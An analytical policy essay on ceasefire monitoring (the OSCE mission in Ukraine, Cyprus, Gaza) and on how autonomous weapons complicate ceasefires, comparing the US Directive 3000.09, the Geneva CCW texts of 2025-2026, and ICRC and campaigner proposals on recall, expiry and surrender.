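The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states including Russia and Ukraine, sent a monitoring mission to Ukraine in March 2014. Its two-page mandate allowed for 100 monitors. War then broke out in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists. Negotiators in Minsk agreed a ceasefire in September 2014 and, after it collapsed, another in February 2015. The mission's job was to monitor both.

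The OSCE monitoring mission in Ukraine grew to 689 monitors by February 2022. An earlier OSCE staffing sheet lists 673 from 43 countries, including 57 Americans and 25 Russians, with about 520 in the east. The monitors were unarmed civilians equipped with 24 fixed cameras, more than 50 short- and medium-range drones, a few long-range drones, acoustic sensors and satellite images. With this equipment, some 600 monitors could cover 15,000 square kilometres, or 25 square kilometres each.

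The mission counted 299,633 ceasefire violations in 2019 and 134,767 in 2020, according to the Kyiv Post. Most of the fall came after a new truce on 27 July 2020, when the daily average dropped from 623 to 33. But by December 2021 the daily average was about five times what it had been a year earlier, Ukrinform (2021) reported.

These totals are a rough guide to how much fighting there was. On 11 February 2022 the OSCE (2022) reported 738 violations in Donetsk region, up from 27 in the previous report, but 277 of the 738 appeared to be live-fire exercises outside the security zone. The totals are also a poor guide to harm. The OSCE (2021) listed 3,742 violations over two weeks in a September 2021 report and confirmed six civilian casualties. Monitors count only what they can see or hear, so a new camera can raise the total even if the fighting hasn't changed.

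The monitoring equipment was itself a target. On 29 June 2021 a long-range drone lost both its satellite-navigation signals while trying to land at its base in government-held territory, and the mission lost the drone. The OSCE judged that somebody had jammed it. Another OSCE (2021) report covers a day when recorded violations in the two regions rose from 44 to 583. Gunfire brought down one of the mission's small drones, signal interference brought down another, and a third came back damaged. These losses, which happened on both sides of the line, reduced what monitors could see just as the fighting got worse.

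The main problem was that nobody had to answer for a violation, and better equipment would not have solved it. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible. It stated in its leaflets that it reported facts and did not conduct investigations, and that it was "up to the sides to stop the fighting". *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) lists the inability to attribute violations among the mission's main limitations.

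Naming whoever broke the ceasefire would probably not have been enough either. Charap and colleagues describe a complicated set of committees with no power to act on the reports. A joint centre of Russian and Ukrainian officers was supposed to help the two armies keep the ceasefire, but the Russian officers left in December 2017. The Minsk agreements set no penalties, gave no precise coordinates for the lines between the armies, and did not mention Russia as a party to the war. The OSCE decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block a stronger mandate. Monitoring may even have encouraged some violations, because a commander who wanted to warn the enemy could rely on monitors to notice the violation.

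The truce of July 2020 is the best evidence that the shooting fell because the two sides decided to shoot less. Violations fell almost twenty-fold, although the mission was much the same in August as it had been in June. Monitors can make it easier to stick to such a decision, and they can help arrange local truces. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) describes local truces that the mission helped to bring about, although its original mandate did not mention them. *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, written for The Loop by researchers who studied the mission, concludes that a future mission should make violations matter "rather than just counting" them.

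The UN force in Cyprus shows how much more useful a camera can be when somebody is ready to act on what it shows. In 2005 the UN cut the force from 1,224 people to 860. To make up for this, it put six cameras at the points in central Nicosia where most violations happened. Staff in an operations centre could send a patrol as soon as they saw a violation on screen.

### What ceasefires since 2025 have provided for

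Proposals for Ukraine must cover a much longer front. Charap and colleagues measure the line at up to 3,300 kilometres, including coasts and borders where there is little fighting. Staffing it at the level of past peacekeeping missions would take about 330,000 people, or 100 per kilometre. The OSCE had little more than one monitor per kilometre in the Donbas. Sensors would have to do most of the monitoring: cameras on tethered balloons over forests, long-range drones over the open steppe, microphones in towns, and buoys and unmanned boats in the Black Sea. AI would help a central office sort through the data. Charap and colleagues would also make interference with a sensor itself a violation, which the experience of 2021 supports.

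*Enabling Peace* (2026), from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, also recommends layers of sensors on land, in the air and at sea, but as a complement to people. The European Leadership Network (2025) proposes listening for explosions through the ground and the air. A Norwegian institute has used this method to detect and locate artillery and missile strikes in Ukraine from great distances, including strikes far behind the front. Detecting those strikes matters because, according to CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, violations are more likely to be mass drone attacks on cities than tanks crossing a demilitarised zone.

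These remain proposals while the war goes on, and small drones would make them much harder to carry out. Radar can trace a shell's curved path back to the gun, but a drone can turn several times on its way, so its path may not show where it took off. Many drones carry less explosive than an artillery shell, so a distant seismic station may not detect the blast.

In Gaza, the United States brokered a ceasefire in October 2025 and set up a centre in southern Israel, with about 200 American troops, to oversee it. Israeli forces withdrew to what became known as the yellow line, but they began marking it with painted concrete blocks only after the ceasefire had started, so at first people there could not see where it was. The United States was also Israel's main arms supplier, which gave Palestinians a reason to doubt its neutrality. Charap and colleagues warn that a monitor can undermine trust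 in a ceasefire even if it only appears biased.

The truce that halted the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 had no monitors and no published text. Donald Trump announced it on social media. A few hours after it took effect, Israel said that Iran had fired missiles at it, which Iran denied. Israeli aircraft were already on their way to retaliate when Trump publicly told Israel to call them back, and Israel limited its response to striking a radar site. The truce held that morning because an outside power intervened within hours, although nobody had established whether Iran had fired the missiles.

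### A strike one hour into the ceasefire

If an autonomous drone destroys a truck and kills three soldiers an hour after a ceasefire begins, the drone may have malfunctioned, it may have lost its link and never received the stop order, or somebody may have sent it deliberately. The truck would look the same in all three cases, but other evidence may differ.

| Evidence | Malfunction | Lost link | Deliberate order |
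|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Before noon | Before noon | Possibly after noon |
| The drone's log, if it survives | Shows a valid stop order, then an attack | Shows no stop order | May show a new order or an altered deadline |
| Other drones | Those with the same fault may also attack | A few scattered strikes, ending as batteries run down | Strikes that fit a plan |
| The owner's conduct | Can ground that model and share the log | Can warn the enemy which drones are out of contact | May deny everything or follow up with troops |

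If the drone's battery lets it fly for only 40 minutes, a drone that struck at 13:00 must have taken off at 12:20 or later. A link lost before noon therefore can't explain the strike, unless the drone had been waiting on the ground with its motors off.

If the army that owns the weapons signs its stop orders digitally, monitors with the public key and their own receivers near the front could also check whether a genuine order went out at noon and whether jamming blocked it. The jamming might have come from the side that was attacked, so both sides have an interest in keeping agreed frequencies clear in the last hours before a ceasefire.

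The number of strikes also helps to distinguish lost links from a deliberate attack. Suppose 30 drones are out of contact at noon, and each independently has a 1 in 30 chance of finding a target in the next hour. The chance of at least one strike is then about 64 per cent, so both sides should expect a single strike. The chance of five or more is only about 0.3 per cent, so lost links would be a poor explanation for five strikes. But this reasoning fails if the drones share a software fault, because they could then all attack at once, which would look like an offensive.

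None of these tests will catch a careful cheat. A commander who wants to hit a target after a ceasefire begins at noon can launch a drone without an antenna at 11:55 and later blame a lost link. The drone will be out of contact, but only because the commander chose one that would be. Wreckage can help, as it did after the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia. A missing antenna proves that the owner accepted the risk of an attack after noon, whether or not anyone intended one.

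The 1907 Hague regulations, which apply to wars between states, give less weight to the cause of a violation than one might expect. Article 41 allows the injured side to demand only punishment and compensation. It might apply to civilians who fly a home-made drone across the line without orders, but it doesn't cover an army's drone, even if an officer launched it in defiance of the ceasefire.

Article 40 lets the injured side resume fighting after a serious violation if the case is urgent. It doesn't mention intent or define "serious", so a malfunction that killed 50 people could arguably count as a serious violation, while a deliberate shot that hit nobody might not. Urgency is easier to judge, since one stray drone hardly requires an immediate counter-attack, but a salvo may.

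Article 40 gives the injured side a right that it doesn't have to use, so it can wait for an investigation. The remedy in Article 41 would often suit an accident better, and the parties are free to write something similar into their own agreement. They could promise compensation for any strike by a weapon that was already out of contact, provided its owner hands over the records within a day. Charap and colleagues suggest other penalties short of war, such as holding the unit's commander responsible or letting the injured side take a military step that the ceasefire would otherwise forbid.

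### Records that nobody can rewrite

Records are useful only if their owner can't alter them after the strike. Mark Gubrud, a researcher then at Princeton, and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to ensure this for a different purpose. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, imagine a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. Armies would have to be able to prove that a person had ordered each attack:

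1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. A camera films the operator's hands.
2. The army keeps this record. A sealed device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the time of the command and a hash of the record.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fired.
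4. Inspectors visit regularly and copy the hashes and times from the boxes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the army produces the record, and the inspectors check it against the hash.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, so the inspectors would notice any tampering, but they can't reconstruct the file from the hash. The army can therefore keep its secrets until it has to account for a particular attack.

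During a ceasefire, a record of a command issued after noon would show that the attack was deliberate. Proving innocence would be much harder, because an attack drone that explodes on impact destroys the record in its glass box, and an army could use a drone it had never registered. A missing record could therefore result from either a lost communications link or cheating.

A similar method would help with lost links. Shortly before noon, each army could list the weapons it can't reach, with their launch times, search areas and remaining battery life, and give the monitors a hash of the list. If one of those weapons struck, the army could reveal the list to show that it was written before the strike. A commander planning an attack could put the drones on the list in advance, so the army should also have to declare how many weapons are on it. Monitors might believe that an army had lost contact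 with thirty drones after a day of heavy jamming, but they would need an explanation for 3,000.

### Why software is harder to inspect than guns

Both armies might also promise to switch off their autonomous weapons. With artillery, inspectors can count the guns in a depot, note the serial numbers, seal the doors and leave a camera running. An army that breaks the seals still has to tow the guns along roads, where a satellite or drone may see them.

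Inspectors have nothing comparable to count when they check software. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expect armies to refuse such an inspection as too intrusive. An army might also be able to restore the option just by changing a setting in the software. Inspectors could compare a hash of the program on a drone with that of an approved version, but the drone could be programmed to report the approved hash while running something else. An enemy allowed to read the code could also learn how to fool the weapon if the war resumed.

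The number of drones also makes inspection difficult. Ukraine built nearly two million in 2024. Inspecting each for ten minutes would take more than 330,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 165 people, and someone could reload the first drones long before the inspectors finished.

Physical parts are easier to check. An army could remove the warheads or batteries and store them in a separate depot, where inspectors could count and seal them as they would guns. The European Leadership Network suggests that seismic and acoustic sensors could help guard weapon stores. These measures work best for large drones with purpose-built warheads. Depot inspections will not stop soldiers from strapping a grenade to a shop-bought camera drone, which takes minutes.

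Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be far simpler to verify than a ban on autonomous ones, because inspectors can see that a vehicle has no room for people. Similarly, if a ceasefire agreement bans all armed drones from a demilitarised zone, monitors who film one attacking there have found a violation without having to work out who or what was steering it.

Monitors who inspect depots won't find weapons that are already in the field. The side that deployed them can give monitors the coordinates of mines and of drones waiting on the ground, if it kept good records. If a drone has been out of contact since before the ceasefire began, monitors can only find out when its battery should run out and try to keep people out of its search area until then.

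## What current rules and proposals require

Armies largely decide how a drone will behave in a ceasefire long before one begins, when they choose its sensors, radio and battery. A law or policy on autonomous weapons could shape those choices by requiring that the weapon or its user spare people who surrender, that someone be able to stop an attack after launch, and that the weapon stop operating at a set time.

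The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions clearly prohibits attacking a person who has surrendered, whatever the weapon. It also requires attackers to break off an attack once they learn that the target is protected, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build a weapon that still accepts orders during an attack. Treaties require some mines to expire on a schedule but don't require this of drones.

### The American directive

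The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version requires developers to show in testing that a weapon completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time.

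Suppose a commander sends out a weapon for 48 hours and loses contact with it after one hour, and a ceasefire begins after six. The directive requires the weapon to stop when the 48 hours are up, because it can't consult an operator. But the weapon could attack for the first 42 hours of the ceasefire without exceeding its limit. The directive also sets no maximum, so the commander could have chosen 48 days.

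The directive is weaker on recall. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off, and the department's AI principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither rule guarantees a working link to every weapon in flight. The deactivation principle may not cover a drone that hits a truck five minutes into a ceasefire, since the drone could be working as its engineers intended.

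The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has no clause specifically about recognising surrender. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the law of war, so the duty to spare a surrendering soldier falls on them. The directive is internal policy, so it gives enemy soldiers no rights, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or any other country. It is becoming more important because the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

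### The Geneva text

International talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Its 1996 protocol set the 30-day and 120-day limits for mines. A Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting "elements" that a future agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain.

Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, states should limit how long and where an autonomous weapon operates and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it "in a timely manner", that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.

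Because the draft uses "and/or" rather than "and", a weapon doesn't need both a receiver and a way to expire. A drone without an antenna could comply by destroying itself on schedule. Unlike the mine rules, the draft sets no deadline for this, so a drone that destroyed itself after a year would also count as having a limited duration. The draft also says only that states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must".

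The draft never mentions surrender. It does require armies to use these weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law (the law of war), which includes the duty to spare people who surrender. But the draft repeats the ban on attacking civilians in a separate clause and has no such clause for soldiers who are out of the fight. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five working papers for the group's 2026 sessions. In one of them, the Human Flag Association, the small Swiss organization that designed a surrender signal, tried to raise the subject of signalling to machines.

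The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The fullest account is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons; drafting to continue until 2028"), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The text keeps the limits on duration and area, but now requires states to make deactivation possible only as far as feasible. Earlier CCW protocols define feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If the same meaning applies here, an army could argue that jamming made recall unfeasible. It would have more trouble explaining why it left out a timer, which jamming doesn't affect.

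The December draft also banned the use of weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. In August the ICRC named that ban as one to keep, and after the final session it reported that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was missing from the adopted text. Such a ban matters for the end of a war because someone who launches a weapon that can wait for months can't anticipate whether the war will still be going on when it attacks. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the final session, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

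### Which drones the text covers

The September text excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the time. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the group's Dutch chair explained that a weapon can fall outside the definition if people have themselves picked out the particular enemy formation it is sent against. It falls inside if they name only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

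This boundary probably excludes drones that lock on to a target an operator has marked and then fly the last stretch alone. The Geneva text would then add no protection for a soldier who drops his rifle in the 36 seconds between lock-on and impact, although existing law still protects him. The American directive is wider, because its testing rules also apply to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack targets that an operator has selected.

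The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia probably meets the definition, since investigators think it was searching for propane tanks. It had no antenna, so nobody could have deactivated it by radio. Whether it met the December standard would depend on whether it had a working self-destruct mechanism. A flat battery might stop a drone from flying but leave a live warhead on the ground.

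### What the Red Cross and campaigners want

The Red Cross would avoid most of the problem of recognising surrender by banning autonomous weapons that target people. In a working paper for the final Geneva session, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Those objects include tanks and warships, but not lorries or propane tanks, which become targets only because of how an army uses them.

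Under those rules, no weapon would search for infantry, so none would have to interpret raised hands in a trench. But a weapon searching for tanks might still attack one whose crew was surrendering, or kill soldiers standing beside it with their hands up.

A ban on targeting people would do little to stop attacks when a war ends, because a weapon that targets only tanks can keep attacking them after an armistice. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations separately call for limits on where, on what scale and for how long a weapon operates, though they don't specify a number of hours. They also call for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation.

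Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, proposed a similar combination in its 2019 outline of a treaty, which would ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control and some weapons that use sensors to target people. The outline lists the ability to intervene after activation, and limits on when and where a weapon operates, as ways to achieve meaningful control. It doesn't strictly require either, so a short-range weapon without a receiver might still be allowed if its other limits were tight enough.

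### Where governments stand

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. So a state could presumably decide that choosing a drone's search area before launch is enough control.

China's 2022 working paper proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which would apparently need to have all five characteristics it lists: being lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to terminate once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. On that reading, a drone with no antenna and fixed software would escape the ban because it doesn't evolve. At the preparatory meeting, China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

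Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that it creates no new obligations. Its delegate added that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Türkiye, Israel, the United States, Britain, South Korea and Japan resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc.

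Ukraine's documented position is mostly about its own forces, which officially field no weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Its circumstances are the best argument for such weapons, because its drones have to operate despite Russian jamming every day.

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to start negotiating an "instrument" on these weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. An "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so a vote in favour did not commit a country to binding rules such as a treaty.

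### The review conference of November 2026

The better measure of support for a treaty comes from the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its midpoint, campaigners had counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that also puts the number at nearly 100. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 countries ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

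The CCW decides by consensus, so 98 countries could not outvote one. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates carried on informally. The final document records that the members could adopt neither an agenda nor rules of procedure, but doesn't name the countries responsible.

The members disagreed about what to produce and how long to negotiate. The United States proposed five more years of work, with a first version of a non-binding document by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol that same year. A protocol is a binding addition to the convention. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested 15 days of talks a year and a draft protocol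 by 2028. France wanted a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts.

Negotiators announced a deal on Saturday 21 November. Under the conference's final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, the expert group is to elaborate by consensus an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out. The document doesn't use the word "negotiate" and leaves the instrument's legal nature open. The experts are also to recommend what legal form it should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members in 2028.

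The previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW 2025), so the group has moved from formulating elements to writing the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator. The campaigners have the better case on legal force, because the recommendation in 2028 also needs consensus, and any government that opposed a treaty in 2026 can still block one.

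The mandate is broad enough for delegates to add a clause on surrender or a maximum operating time. They have 20 days of meetings to do so, and any single country can block either clause.

### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law already protects people who surrender. Article 41 of the 1977 protocol applies to every weapon, so it covers drones even if nobody foresaw them when it was written. Under the Geneva draft, the law also binds states and people, who can't hand their responsibility to a machine. On this view, a commander already breaks the law by sending a weapon that can't spare surrendering soldiers to a place where soldiers are likely to surrender. The United States added in a working paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians.

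Special rules for autonomous weapons could lower the existing standard. If a treaty required deactivation only where feasible, an army might treat that as permission to launch weapons it can't recall, and cite its compliance if one of them killed someone who was surrendering. Negotiators could prevent this with a clause that keeps every existing duty in force.

Existing law is weak where its duties depend on what the attacker knows. If nobody is watching and the software isn't designed to detect surrender, the attacker may never learn that the target is protected, and the duty to break off the attack never takes effect. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 partly fill this gap, but it is arguable whether they require the attacker to install a camera link or suitable software. They may not bind the United States or Türkiye, which haven't joined the protocol.

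The gap in the law is wider at the end of a war. An armistice obliges a state to stop attacking, but no general rule requires it to build weapons that will stop when the armistice begins. A government could sign in good faith and then break the armistice with a drone it had launched before signing. A treaty could add a maximum operating time or a duty to make weapons expire before an agreed ceasefire, neither of which the law now requires.

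### Would a ban on targeting people work?

Supporters of a treaty argue that machines can't apply the law on surrender, so states should not let them attack people. Public evidence supports the claim about machines for now, since no known test shows that a weapon can reliably recognise a surrendering soldier in combat. A ban would protect soldiers without waiting for manufacturers to publish error rates. Inspectors would still struggle to check the software, but if a weapon had attacked infantry, its victims would be evidence of that.

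If software became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, a ban might lead to more deaths. The United States prefers a non-binding document partly because governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. The point about speed is reasonable, but a voluntary document is also easy to ignore in a war, when commanders are under the most pressure to ignore it.

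A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that joined it, and it might begin without the United States, Russia or Israel. In May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 members were parties to its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the weapon before armies had used it. Japan argued in 2024 for effective rules that include the countries with advanced technology, and preferred them to binding provisions. Its concern is understandable, since China, North Korea and Russia are its neighbours. But waiting for every country with advanced technology to agree would let any one of them delay the rules. A treaty among willing countries would at least protect soldiers who surrender to its members' weapons.

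### Weapons built for jammed battlefields

The most practical objection comes from armies that use autonomy because their radio links fail. If the law required a working link throughout an attack, every weapon would have to stop whenever the enemy jammed it, so either side could disarm the other by jamming. Ukraine could hardly accept such a rule while Russia ignored it.

The Geneva texts don't contain that rule. The December draft let armies choose between deactivation and self-destruction, and the September text requires deactivation only where feasible. The Red Cross's call for timely intervention comes closest, but it still allows a receive-only link, which may pick up a stop order when the jamming pauses.

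The objection is much weaker against a duty to expire, because a timer can shut a weapon down without a communications link. This duty would mainly restrict weapons that wait for days or months, which are also the ones most likely to outlast a war. An army that wants to keep them could accept renewable authority with a longer limit, or give more notice before a ceasefire.

### The texts compared

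| Text | Spare people who surrender? | Able to stop an attack after launch? | End at a set time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | Yes, whatever the weapon | Attackers must break off when they learn the target is protected; no duty to build in recall | No |
| 1996 CCW protocol on mines | No special rule | No | Yes, for scattered anti-personnel mines and some others: 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, with a backup by 120 |
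| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only through the general duty to follow the law of war | Procedures to deactivate functions, but no guaranteed link | Yes, but the commander chooses the time |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Only through the general duty to follow the law | Should allow timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or similar | Should limit duration; no number |
| Geneva text, September 2026 | Through its restatement of the law of war | As far as feasible | Limits on duration; no number |
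| Red Cross proposals | Mostly avoids the question by banning weapons that target people | Yes, through timely intervention and deactivation | Limits on duration; no number |
| Stop Killer Robots' outline (2019) | Partly avoids the question by banning some weapons that target people | One way to achieve meaningful control | One way to achieve meaningful control; no number |
| China's proposal (2022) | Through the general law of war | Bans unstoppable weapons only if they have four other features | No |
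| CCW mandate, November 2026 | To be decided by 2028 | To be decided by 2028 | To be decided by 2028 |
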